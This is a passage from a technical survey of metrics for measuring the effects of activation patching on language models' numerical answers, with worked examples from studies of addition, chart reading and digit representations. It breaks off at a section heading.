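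Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, average the probabilities themselves over the answer's positions. They patched the attention heads of Gemma 2 2B on additions of numbers with one to eight digits, using 1,000 pairs of problems for each combination of lengths. If a model gives three of the correct digits in a four-digit answer a probability of 1 and the fourth a probability of 0, the average is 0.75, but the probability of the correct answer is 0. Averaging also limits the measured effect of a head that controls a single digit to at most 0.5 in a two-digit answer and 0.11 in a nine-digit one. This limit doesn't undermine their main comparison, because correlating the pattern of effects across heads ignores their overall size. They found three different patterns, one for operands of equal length, one for additions with a one-digit operand and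 one for the rest.

### What supplied digits hide

With teacher forcing, the model never continues from a digit that the patch has changed. Suppose the receiving run's answer is 199, the source run's is 200, and the patch mostly affects the first digit. After patching, the model writes 2 as the first digit with probability 0.8, but it still favours 9 in the later positions.

| Answer | First digit | Second digit | Third digit | Probability |
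|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.196 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.072 |
| 299 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.684 |

The first-token margin is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 in favour of 200, so the patch appears to have worked. The whole-answer margin is ln(0.072 / 0.196) = −1.00. If the whole-answer margin was −6 in the receiving run and 6 in the source run, the normalised effect is 0.42, which looks like partial success. But when the model generates freely, it most often answers 299, which is about a hundred away from both candidates and isn't included in either score.

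*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* compares two ways of applying KL divergence to such outputs. Write P for the unpatched model and P′ for the patched one. Next-token patching supplies the expected answer's tokens, t*, and adds up the divergences at each position:

$$D_{KL}\big(P(t_1) \,\|\, P'(t_1)\big) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} D_{KL}\big(P(t_i \mid t^*_{<i}) \,\|\, P'(t_i \mid t^*_{<i})\big)$$

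Joint-token patching measures the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete answers. For two tokens this is

$$D_{KL}\big(P(t_1) \,\|\, P'(t_1)\big) + \sum_{t_1} P(t_1)\, D_{KL}\big(P(t_2 \mid t_1) \,\|\, P'(t_2 \mid t_1)\big)$$

For example, suppose the expected first digit is 7, but the unpatched model writes 7 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4. The patch has no effect on the first digit or on what follows a 7. After a 6, the patch changes the probabilities of the two possible next digits from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each. Next-token patching gives 0 because it doesn't measure what follows a 6. Joint-token patching gives 0.4 × 0.368 = 0.147.

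Joint-token patching still weights each first digit by how often the unpatched model writes it. If a patch makes the model start with a 3 that it would otherwise never write, the digits after the 3 don't affect the score. Reversing the divergence, so that the patched model supplies the weights, would include them. Either direction takes a lot of computation for long answers because the number of possible beginnings grows tenfold with each digit, and the paper says joint-token patching needs approximations.

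The paper therefore uses next-token patching to study addition in Gemma 2 2B across 64 combinations of operand lengths. It estimates the effects from gradients instead of running every patch. The important connections differ between groups of problems, such as those with a longer first operand and those with a longer second one. Reversing the operands changes accuracy by more than 20% in some cases. The method gives the model the correct earlier digits even on long additions that it usually gets wrong, so the score measures how the model continues a correct answer, not how it arrives at its own wrong ones.

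### Letting the model write its answer

The most direct test is to have the patched model generate text and check whether it equals the predicted answer. This exact-match test catches the 299 in the earlier example but, like accuracy, misses any change too small to alter the text.

Exact match and sequence log-probability can disagree considerably. In an experiment without patching, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* supplied reasoning for 100 additions to two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one that had received only supervised fine-tuning and one that had completed all its post-training. When both were given two thirds of the fine-tuned version's reasoning, the correct answer had an average log-probability of −6.8 in the fine-tuned version and −9.9 in the final one, yet they answered correctly about equally often (19% and 20% of the time). An answer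 that is already very unlikely can become far less likely without changing what the model writes.

When the model generates a multi-digit answer, it computes the second digit at the position of the first, which didn't exist when the researcher patched the prompt. The patch can still affect the second digit by changing the first digit, which the model then takes as input, or through layers above the patched one, which can attend back to the patched position. If the patch replaces the last layer's output, it can affect the second digit only by changing the first, because there is no higher layer to attend to the patched position.

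In the earlier example, the receiving run would write 347 and the source run 582. Patching the last layer's output at the end of the prompt makes the model write 5. The model then continues without a patch and may well write 547. Repeating the patch at each new position, with states from the source run's own answer, produces 582. In the last layer, though, this only copies the source run's output, so it doesn't help locate the calculation.

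A paper that reports generated answers therefore needs to specify whether the patch is repeated. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) specifies that it copies one state from a run with written-out reasoning into the last prompt position of a run that answers directly, and that generation starts only afterwards. Code that overwrites "the last position" can repeat the patch by accident, because it acts on every new token unless the researcher switches it off. This puts a state from the prompt into the middle of the answer.

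### Restoring answers in chart reading

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses whole-answer scores to study how two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, read the exact value of a bar. Each original chart has a counterfactual version with one factor changed, such as the bar's height, the axis scale or the legend. The researchers run the model on the counterfactual chart and copy in activations from the original. In each run, the margin M is the sequence log-probability of the original answer minus that of the counterfactual answer. The normalised restoration R is the normalised effect calculated from these margins. If M is −6 for the counterfactual, 6 for the original and 3 after the patch, R is 0.75.

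The researchers don't clip R to the range from 0 to 1. A value above 1 means the patched run favours the original answer more strongly than the original run does, and a value below 0 means the patch moved the model further towards the counterfactual answer. Clipping would also distort averages. If two patches have R values of −0.3 and 0.3, their average is 0, but clipping the first value to 0 would raise the average to 0.15 and make noise look like an effect.

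When only the bar's height changed, the researchers could patch either the image tokens around the top of the bar, where the charts differ, or those covering the body, where they look the same. These are the average restorations over 500 chart pairs:

| Patched region | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the bar | 0.783 | 0.936 |
| Body of the bar | 0.328 | 0.490 |

Patching the top restores far more than patching the body, even though the body covers over twice as many tokens. The body's effect is still considerable for a region with no visible change, probably because the image encoder mixes information about the height into neighbouring tokens before the language layers receive them.

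Another experiment traced information from the legend to the question. The researchers swapped the two series in the legend, then restored the original legend's states, which brought R to 0.967 in Qwen and 0.910 in InternVL. They then reset the tokens that name the series in the question to their counterfactual states at a deeper layer, and R fell to 0.541 in Qwen and 0.701 in InternVL. Resetting other positions lowered R by at most 0.035. Much of the legend's effect therefore passes through the series name in the question.

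The study also combined states from two source charts. Suppose the bar in the receiving chart shows 20. One source chart has a taller bar that shows 25, and the other has twice the axis scale, so the same bar shows 40. A model that combines the new height with the new scale should answer 50, which is not the answer for either source chart. After both patches, the combined value, 50 in this example, was the most likely of the four values in 99.6% of cases for InternVL and 90.8% for Qwen, with average restorations of 0.977 and 0.803. When both states came from a single chart with both changes, Qwen's figures rose to 99.6% and 0.867, while InternVL's stayed the same.

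These percentages compare only four candidate answers, and the researchers note that they don't measure accuracy in free generation. If a patched model would write 45, the highest-scoring of 20, 25, 40 and 50 still counts as its answer. The results also apply only to charts that the models read correctly. Both models answered all four versions correctly in 4,903 of 10,000 sets, and the researchers drew their 500 test sets from those.

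The score's formula doesn't mention an end marker. If the scored answers lack one, the score would always favour 2 in a pair such as 2 and 23. Such pairs should be uncommon, since at least three quarters of the original answers have two digits. The experiment that combines two charts avoids the problem because all its candidates lie between 11 and 90.

### Changing a carry

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tests whether a patch can change a carry while the model works through an addition in writing. It uses pairs of problems that differ in whether a carry enters a particular column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. The main patch replaces the states at layer 27 of 32 for the eight tokens just before the model works out that column. The score is the change in the log-probability margin between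 the digit expected after the swap and the original digit, compared with a control patch from the same problem.

On 64 controlled pairs, patching changed the target digit's score by an average of −0.006 nats (units of natural logarithm) in the fine-tuned version and −0.016 in the final one. The patched models never produced the complete predicted answer. Zero successes in 64 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, so patching may occasionally succeed, but not reliably. The other digits stayed the same in 92.2% of cases, so the failure wasn't mainly due to changes elsewhere in the answer.

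The study then scored 15 pairs from the models' naturally written reasoning, swapping the carry in both directions. It patched two layers and also copied states between the two versions of the model, which gives eight combinations.

| | Average effect across the eight combinations |
|---|---|
| Target digit | 0.21 to 0.38 nats |
| Complete answer | 0.02 to 0.13 nats |

An effect of 0.38 nats multiplies the odds of the predicted digit over the original one by 1.46, but 0.13 nats multiplies the odds of the complete answer by only 1.14. For the complete answer, six of the eight confidence intervals include zero. Reporting only the target digit would have shown a positive effect in every combination. The models generated no text in this test, so it doesn't show what they would have written. The study calls these results exploratory because the controlled test had failed and only 15 of 128 candidate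 pairs had suitable reasoning.

A method that learned which part of a state to swap, instead of replacing the whole state, did produce some complete answers. In the final version, the swap changed the target digit to the predicted one in 14.1% of 64 cases and produced the full predicted answer in 12.5%. In the fine-tuned version, both figures were 1.6%. The learned part covered about half of the state's dimensions, so even the successful swaps don't isolate a compact representation of the carry.

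The same study gives weak evidence that effects can grow when the model generates its own text. With a fixed text, blocking attention to statements about carries affected the fine-tuned version less than the final one. When the two versions generated their own continuations with attention still blocked, they were disrupted to a similar degree. This may be because small changes build up as the model continues from its own altered text. But the generation test blocked pairs of statements and the fixed-text test blocked single ones, so the results aren't directly comparable.

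### Free-form output

When there is no expected answer, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* proposes "clean-to-clean" patching, which uses the model's own response as the reference. The researcher first samples a response, then runs the model on the prompt with padding tokens in place of the response and saves the activations. Finally, the researcher runs the model on the prompt with the actual response, patching in activations from the padded run. A component matters if patching it makes the response less predictable.

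The paper applies the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on true-or-false questions about sports. It finds that the important components are more consistent across random subsets of the questions when the models reason step by step. The paper doesn't test the method on numerical answers, where it would have two drawbacks. The response is fixed, so the model still can't continue from an altered digit. The padded run also contains none of the response, so the score would combine components that determine the number with those needed for grammar or formatting. Changing only the number in the response would give a more specific comparison.

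### Probability above a threshold with several digits

Teacher forcing can also extend the greater-than score to tokenizers that split years and other numbers into digits. Suppose the answer has three digits and any value above 732 is correct. Adding up all 267 correct answers separately is unnecessary, because a number that starts with 8 or 9 is above 732 whatever follows. With d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the three digits,

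$$P(\text{above } 732) = P(d_1 > 7) + P(7)\,P(d_2 > 3 \mid 7) + P(7)\,P(3 \mid 7)\,P(d_3 > 2 \mid 73)$$

This formula is a derivation from the chain rule of probability, not a score that any of the studies above report. Suppose the first digit is above 7 with a probability of 0.10 and equal to 7 with a probability of 0.85. After a 7, the second digit is above 3 with a probability of 0.4 and equal to 3 with a probability of 0.5. After "73", the third digit is above 2 with a probability of 0.6. The total is

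$$0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.4 + 0.85 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.10 + 0.34 + 0.255 = 0.695$$

A single run on the prompt followed by "73" gives all the probabilities needed. Supplying these digits doesn't hide other answers here, because the formula covers every way of exceeding 732.

Suppose a patch leaves the first digit's probabilities unchanged but lowers the probability of a second digit above 3 from 0.4 to 0.1, and the probability of a second digit equal to 3 from 0.5 to 0.2. The total falls to 0.10 + 0.085 + 0.102 = 0.287, but a first-token score would show no effect.

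The same approach works for Hanna's prompts in a model with single-digit tokens. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the probability of a later year is P(d₁ > 3) + P(3) P(d₂ > 2 | 3), where d₁ and d₂ are now the last two digits of the year. Cutoff sharpness depends only on the probabilities of 33 and 31, which both begin with 3. For a start year of 1739, it would depend on those of 40 and 38, so the researcher would need the model's predictions after both "4" and "3".

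The formula is valid only if all answers have the same length. If the model can write shorter or longer numbers, a first digit of 8 might be the start of 85, which is below 732, and a first digit of 1 might be the start of 1000, which is above it. The researcher then has to use the end marker to separate the lengths and apply the threshold to each one.

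## Measuring how far the answer moves

If a patch moves a model's answer from 733 to 999, the probability that the answer exceeds 732 doesn't change. To measure the move, the researcher can let the patched model write its answer and compare that number (the decoded value) with the number the model writes without the patch.

### The value shift ratio

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) did this in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* with Mistral 7B, an open model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. They asked it to add two four-digit numbers, as in "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" It gets most of these problems right. In the source run, they replaced the first operand with 9999. They then copied the residual stream at one layer and one position from that run into the run on the original question and recorded the new answer.

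Write o for the answer in the receiving run, o′ for the answer in the source run and o* for the answer in the patched run. The value shift ratio is

$$E = \frac{|o^* - o|}{|o' - o|}$$

The patching effect is 0 if the patch doesn't change the answer, and 1 if the patch changes the answer as much as replacing the whole operand does.

Before layer 14, patching the operand's digits had a large effect and patching the last token of the prompt had very little. After layer 20, the reverse was true. Patching the words around the numbers had almost no effect at any layer, which is surprising because the operands' values are available at many of those positions. In LLaMA 2 7B, the researchers could estimate an operand at any later position with a linear probe, a regression that predicts a quantity from the model's internal states. They conclude that the model only stores the number at most positions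 and uses it at just a few.

### Why the first digit scores highest

Zhu and colleagues say the ratio is meant for qualitative rather than quantitative analysis. Their worked example, in which they patch one digit of 5678 at a time at layer 8, shows the problem with using it quantitatively. The ratios below follow from the answers they report.

| Patched digit | Answer | Equivalent problem | Value shift ratio |
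|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 | 0 |
| 5 → 9 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 | 0.926 |
| 6 → 9 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 | 0.069 |
| 7 → 9 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 | 0.005 |
| 8 → 9 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 | 0.0002 |
| Whole operand replaced | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 | 1 |

All four digit patches worked perfectly. Each changed one digit of the operand to 9 and left the others unchanged, and the four shifts of 4000, 300, 20 and 1 add up to the full shift of 4321. Yet the ratio for the first digit is 4,000 times the ratio for the last, because the digits differ in place value and in how much each one changed.

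Zhu and colleagues report that the earlier a digit appears, the more patching it changes the answer. This pattern comes mostly from decimal notation and doesn't hold for every operand. If the first operand were 9123, patching its thousands digit would change nothing, because the digit is already 9. A perfect patch of the hundreds digit would score 800 / 876 = 0.91.

The ratio also barely distinguishes success from failure in the units column, where a perfect patch scores 0.0002 and a patch that does nothing scores 0. A better score for a single digit divides the shift by the shift that the patch should produce. If the patch should change a digit from d to d′ in the column worth 10ᵏ, the score is

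$$\frac{o^* - o}{(d' - d) \times 10^k}$$

All four patches in the table score 1 on this measure. The measure also makes anomalies easier to see. Zhu and colleagues found that patching the last digit had a larger effect in early layers than they expected, and they don't know why. The units digit can change the sum by at most 9, so a visible effect on the value shift ratio probably means the patch also disturbed other digits.

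Using 9999 as the source operand has a drawback too. All its digits are the same, so a patch that put the source's thousands digit in the hundreds column would look like a correct patch of the hundreds digit. A source operand of 9867 would separate the two cases. It would also test decreases, because the last two digits of 5678 would fall by 1 each.

### Direction and overshoot

Suppose a patch on the same problem made the model answer 2591. This is 4321 below the original answer of 6912, whereas the source run's answer is 4321 above it. The value shift ratio is 1 in both cases because the absolute value removes the direction. The signed version is

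$$R = \frac{o^* - o}{o' - o}$$

It gives −1 for 2591 and 1 for 11233. This is the normalised effect from the first section, with the decoded value as the score.

Signed ratios can cancel in an average. If a patch has a ratio of 1 on half the problems and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, which looks like no effect. Reporting the average absolute ratio next to the signed average reveals the effect.

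Neither version has an upper limit. If the patched model adds a zero and writes 69120, the ratio is 62208 / 4321 = 14.4. In a sample of 100 problems, that one answer would raise the average by 0.14, about twice the table's ratio for a perfect hundreds patch. A median is less sensitive to such outliers. The formula also can't score outputs that contain no readable number, so the researcher has to decide what to do with them.

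### Absolute, relative and logarithmic error

A researcher who knows which answer a patch should produce can directly measure how far the model's answer is from it. Absolute error is the size of the difference between the two answers, and relative error divides that difference by the expected answer. Logarithmic error is the difference between the logarithms of the two answers. The logarithms here are base 2, so an answer twice or half the expected one has an error of 1.

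| Expected | Written | Absolute error | Relative error | Logarithmic error | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 833 | 834 | 1 | 0.12% | 0.002 | One wrong |
| 833 | 633 | 200 | 24% | 0.40 | One wrong |
| 800 | 799 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.002 | Three wrong |
| 833 | 83 | 750 | 90% | 3.33 | One missing |
| 833 | 8330 | 7,497 | 900% | 3.32 | One extra |

Absolute error suits quantities with a fixed unit, such as years, where being ten years off means the same in 1200 as in 1800. Relative error makes small and large problems comparable, but it treats high and low answers differently, because a positive answer can be at most 100% too low but any percentage too high. Logarithmic error treats a missing digit and an extra digit almost equally, but it isn't defined for zero or negative numbers, so it can't be used for a subtraction whose result is −42.

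Counting wrong digits helps find which part of a calculation failed, but it exaggerates errors that cross a round number, such as answering 799 instead of 800.

Zhu and colleagues used two of these scales, squared logarithmic error and relative error capped at 100%, in an experiment without patching. They used probes to estimate both operands from the models' internal states, added the two estimates and compared the total with the right answer. The totals weren't exact, but both errors stayed very low, whereas the models' written answers were sometimes far off.

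Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove the effect of place value. The ratios for the four digits of 5678 become 0.94, 0.09, 0.006 and 0.0003, in the same order as before.

### Months, longitudes and other circles

December and January are one month apart, but the difference between 12 and 1 is 11. Longitudes of 179° east and 179° west have the same problem, since they differ by 2° and not by 358°. For quantities that repeat after a period P, the distance is

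$$d(a, b) = \min\big(|a - b|,\; P - |a - b|\big)$$

with P equal to 12 for months, 24 for hours and 360 for degrees.

Signed shifts need the same correction. Suppose the receiving run answers November, the source run answers February and the patched run answers December. The patch has moved the answer one month out of the three between November and February. But using the month numbers directly gives (12 − 11) / (2 − 11) = −0.11, as if the patch had moved the answer slightly away from February. The researcher can correct this by adding or subtracting the period P until each difference lies between −P/2 and P/2. The difference between February and November then becomes 3 instead of −9, and the ratio is 0.33. Pairs exactly half a period apart, such as April and October, are best avoided because the direction between them is arbitrary.

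### Expected value

Like exact match, the decoded value misses any effect too small to change the written answer. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, gives an example. The researchers removed a direction associated with the answer's sign from the outputs of five MLP layers in a Llama model. This reduced the wrong sign's lead from 14.61 to 7.52 logits, dividing its odds by about 1,200, but the wrong sign was still far ahead.

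The expected value responds to changes that don't alter the written answer. It is the average of all the numbers the model could write, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_v v\, p(v)}{\sum_v p(v)}$$

The sums cover only numerical answers, and the denominator corrects for probability on other tokens. In the first section's example, a patch raised the probability of 66 over 73. If the remaining tenth of the probability is on words, the expected value is 72.67 in the receiving run, 67.88 in the patched run and 66.05 in the source run. The normalised effect is

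$$\frac{67.88 - 72.67}{66.05 - 72.67} = 0.72$$

This equals the normalised effect on the probability of 66, because with only two possible numbers the expected value depends only on that probability. The expected value adds information when the model spreads its probability over many numbers.

The expected value can be a number that the model would never write. If a patched model gives 10 and 90 a probability of 0.5 each, the expected value is 50, the same as for a model that always answers 50. If the receiving run's answer is 10 and the source run's is 90, the normalised effect is 0.5 in both cases. It therefore doesn't distinguish a model that has combined the two values into an intermediate one from a model that splits its probability between them.

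Unlikely but very large answers also distort the expected value. If a model writes 42 with probability 0.99 and 5000 with probability 0.01, the expected value of its answer is 91.6.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance compares two whole distributions and takes account of how far apart the numbers are. It is the average distance that probability has to move along the number line to turn one distribution into the other. For whole numbers, the formula is

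$$W(P, Q) = \sum_v |F_P(v) - F_Q(v)|$$

where F(v) is the total probability of v and all smaller numbers. The gap between the two totals at v is the net amount of probability that has to cross from v to v + 1, so adding up the gaps gives the total distance moved.

If a patch moves all the probability from 42 to 43, the totals differ only at 42, where one is 1 and the other is 0, so the distance is 1. If it moves all the probability from 42 to 92, the totals differ by 1 at every number from 42 to 91, so the distance is 50.

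An earlier section described three patches that the ratio score and the logit difference couldn't distinguish. The receiving run's answer was 42 and the source run's was 66. The next table adds the Wasserstein distance between the receiving run and each patched run. For this calculation, the other tokens are treated as words and the numerical probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

| | Ratio score | Change in logit difference | Wasserstein distance |
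|---|---|---|---|
| Answer becomes 43 | 3.5 | 2.08 | 0.8 |
| Answer becomes 92 | 3.5 | 2.08 | 42.2 |
| Answer stays 42, 66 becomes more likely | 3.5 | 2.08 | 1.8 |

KL divergence wouldn't separate the first two patches either, since they move the same amount of probability between tokens that started out equally likely. The Wasserstein distance separates all three. It also ranks the third patch above the first, although only the first changes the written answer, because moving a small amount of probability by 24 adds more to the distance than moving most of it by 1.

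The Wasserstein distance also detects some changes that leave the expected value the same. If the receiving run always answers 50 and the patched run answers 10 or 90 with equal probability, the expected value is 50 in both runs, but the distance is 40.

The Wasserstein distance doesn't solve the earlier problem, where the receiving run answers 10 and the source run answers 90. If the patched run splits its probability evenly between 10 and 90, it is 40 away from each of these runs, and the same is true if it puts all its probability on 50. This is because the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the expected values when one run puts all its probability on a single number and the other run's answers all lie on one side of it. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases, since it is 40 for the even split and 0 for the certain answer, and so do the probabilities of 10 and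 90.

To measure whether a patch brings the output closer to the source run, the researcher can calculate

$$1 - \frac{W(\text{patched}, \text{source})}{W(\text{receiving}, \text{source})}$$

This is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patched run matches the source run. Suppose again that the answer is certain in every run, with 42 in the receiving run and 66 in the source run. A patch that produces 43 scores 1 − 23/24 = 0.04. A patch that produces 92 scores 1 − 26/24 = −0.08, because 92 is further from 66 than 42 is. The signed value shift ratio for 92 is 50/24 = 2.08. It helps to report both measures, because together they show that the answer moved in the right direction but overshot.

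If numbers take several tokens, the researcher needs the probability of each complete number. For three-digit answers in a model with single-digit tokens, this takes 100 sets of next-digit probabilities, one for the first digit, 9 for the second and 90 for the third. For longer numbers, sampling takes less compute. The researcher generates the same number of answers from the patched and unpatched runs, sorts each list and averages the gaps between numbers in the same position. If one run produces 40, 42, 42 and 45 and the other produces 42, 43, 45 and 92, the gaps are 2, 1, 3 and 47, and the estimated distance is 13.25. Two samples from the same run also differ by chance, so the researcher needs to compare two unpatched samples as a baseline.

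For months and other circular quantities, the formula has to let probability move the shorter way around the circle, so that December and January are a distance of 1 apart. It does this if we take the differences between the two cumulative totals and subtract their median from each one before taking absolute values.

### Near misses and errors of ten

The size of an error can also help explain what a component does. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on additions of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.7% of new problems right. They measured how much each layer raised or lowered the logit of every number from 0 to 520 and broke the pattern into waves. Long waves raise the logits of all numbers near the right answer, while short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5,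 5 and 10, raise those of numbers with the right remainder, such as all even numbers.

To see why both are useful, take a wave that peaks at the right answer of 108:

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi (v - 108)}{T}\right)$$

With a period T of 10, the wave is 1 at both 108 and 118, so it doesn't distinguish them, but it falls to 0.81 at 109. With a period of 520, it is still 0.9999 at 109 but falls to 0.82 at 158. Removing the long-period waves should therefore cause errors that are multiples of 10, and removing the short-period ones should cause small errors.

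Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering the waves out of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. They defined long waves as those with periods above 10.4. The table gives the model's accuracy after each intervention.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the MLPs caused errors of 10, 50 and 100, which left the units digit correct. Removing the short waves from attention caused errors smaller than 6. Both interventions lower accuracy, but the error sizes show that they do different kinds of damage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly determines its exact value.

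An average absolute error would be larger for the first intervention, but it wouldn't show that the units digit survived. The error's remainder after division by 10 does show this, because the remainder is 0 whenever the units digit is right. Remainders could be useful for multiplication too. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, proposes patching between problems with odd answers and problems with even answers, to test whether a model can keep the answer's parity while losing its last digit.

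Other models make similar errors without any intervention. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same additions to GPT-J, 93% of its errors were multiples of 10. The figure was 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM 2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that these models also use short waves. But a model that works digit by digit and gets only the tens digit wrong would also be off by a multiple of 10, so the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which method a model uses.

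Answers read from intermediate layers also go from rough to exact. When Zhou and colleagues read the answer from the internal state of the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL between layers 20 and 30, it was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) also reports that the absolute error of values read by probes tends to shrink gradually across layers.

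Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested a related explanation by patching. They propose that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. They fitted this shape to the models' internal states for an operand and patched in the fitted state instead of the real one. Their score was the rise in the right answer's logit, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. These are the largest rises at any layer of GPT-J:

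| State patched in | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| Real state | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Polynomial of the same size | 3.09 |

The helix reproduces 86% of the real state's effect. But this score measures only the right answer's logit, so it doesn't show whether the remaining failures are near misses or errors of 10 or 100. It would also rise if a patch raised the logits of all numbers equally, unlike a difference between two logits. Measuring the size of the errors would further test the helix. Sums of two operands below 100 can reach 198, and without the helix's line, 23 and 123 would be at the same point on every circle. If the model used the line to separate them, patching in only the circles of the sum's representation should produce some errors of exactly 100.

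### Errors in a single digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) argue that models often misread a digit instead of misjudging a quantity. They gave 5,000 additions of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. With four to eight operands, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and that digit often wasn't the last one. For a sum of 833, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

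Comparisons showed the same pattern. The researchers gave the model pairs of numbers that differed in one digit and asked which was larger. The model was wrong on 6% of pairs when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If it compared the numbers as quantities, the last group should have been the easiest.

To test whether the model uses a separate representation for each digit, Levy and Geva changed one digit inside it. Their probes place the ten digits evenly around a circle, with digit t at

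$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

Moving a digit to the opposite side of the circle adds 5 to it, wrapping from 9 back to 0. The researchers did this at layer 3 on prompts such as "375 + 0 =", where flipping the tens digit should change the answer from 375 to 325. They used every number from 0 to 999 and also counted answers as "close" if they missed by about one step in the changed digit.

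| Changed digit | Exact | Close | Margin for "close" | Random numbers within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 100 | Up to 20% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 10 | Up to 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 1 | Up to 0.3% |

The last two columns follow from the definition of "close". The three success rates are similar, but the units digit result is much stronger evidence because a random number would almost never be that close. The rates of exact results are low but well above the 0.1% expected from a random number. A similar intervention on a linear representation of the whole value produced the exact result less than 1% of the time.

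The average signed shift would be misleading in this experiment. Digits from 0 to 4 go up by 5 and digits from 5 to 9 go down by 5, so even perfect interventions would average out to 0. Dividing each shift by the intended shift before averaging avoids this.

Stricter scoring gave cleaner results in later work on the same model. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied additions whose sum is a single token between 200 and 999. He first copied states between problems and counted a patch as successful only if the model wrote the source run's exact sum. Up to layer 16, patching every position except the last succeeded about 99% of the time, and patching the last position never did. From layer 17 on, patching the last position always succeeded, and patching all the others almost never did. Mistral 7B showed a similar change between layers 14 and 20, but the value shift ratio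 mixed this change with the effects of place value.

Yan then edited single digits of the sum. To change 423 to 453, he subtracted a direction associated with a tens digit of 2 and added one associated with 5. He counted only 453 as a success and separately recorded whether the other two digits stayed the same. The directions depended on the next digit to the left, so one learned from sums in the 400s usually failed on sums with a different hundreds digit unless Yan first rotated it to fit that digit.

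Yan also measured how success depended on the size of the edit in digit steps, ignoring place value, so changing 423 to 453, 426 or 723 counts as a change of 3. Unrotated directions did worse on larger edits, while rotated ones did about as well as directions learned in the right context. Replacing one digit of the answer with another never creates a carry in the target number, although Yan suggests that larger edits involve more carrying. The failures might be easier to explain if the study reported the wrong answers. With 453 as the target, 443 would mean the edit was too weak, while 953 would mean it had changed a different digit.

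### Misjudged carries

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found that when a newer model, Qwen3 4B, gets a digit wrong, the digit is usually one step off. They gave the model 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers and studied each digit as the model wrote it. In most errors, the model added the column correctly but got the wrong carry from the columns to its right.

The size of these errors depends on the scale used to measure them. A mistake of one step in the fifth digit from the left changes the sum by 100,000 or 1,000,000, depending on how many digits the sum has. But the relative error is at most 0.01%, and the digit is off by only 1. A patching study would therefore count the same mistake as a serious failure if it used absolute error but as negligible if it used relative error.

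Wen and colleagues explain the errors with a quantity they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1. They propose that the model estimates this quantity with some noise and then rounds it down. In their best fit, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The chance of a wrong carry is 34% when the carry potential is 0.98, 2% when it is 0.90 and practically zero when it is 0.50. The observed error rates follow this pattern fairly well, with an R² of 0.80.

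Two interventions support the explanation. Pushing the final layer's state along a direction associated with a larger carry changed the model's digit from 4 to 5. In the second, the researchers calculated each digit from a column sum and a carry that their probes read from the model, which gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. The carry was the less reliable of the two values, since supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

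The ordinary difference between digits is the safer choice for scoring written digits. It counts 9 and 0 as nine steps apart, and swapping one for the other changes the number by nine units of that digit's place if the other digits stay the same. Levy and Geva's circle places 9 and 0 next to each other, but Wen and colleagues found them far apart in the final layer of Qwen3 4B, and they argue that this makes errors from 9 to 0 unlikely. Both findings can be true, because Levy and Geva studied how other models represent numbers in the prompt, while Wen and colleagues studied the digits a model is about to write.

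If the model rounds a noisy estimate, a patch that shifts the estimate by 0.05 will change the answer when the carry potential is 0.98 but not when it is 0.50. Two studies could then find different average shifts for the same component only because one used more problems close to a carry.

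## Measuring the response to stronger and weaker interventions

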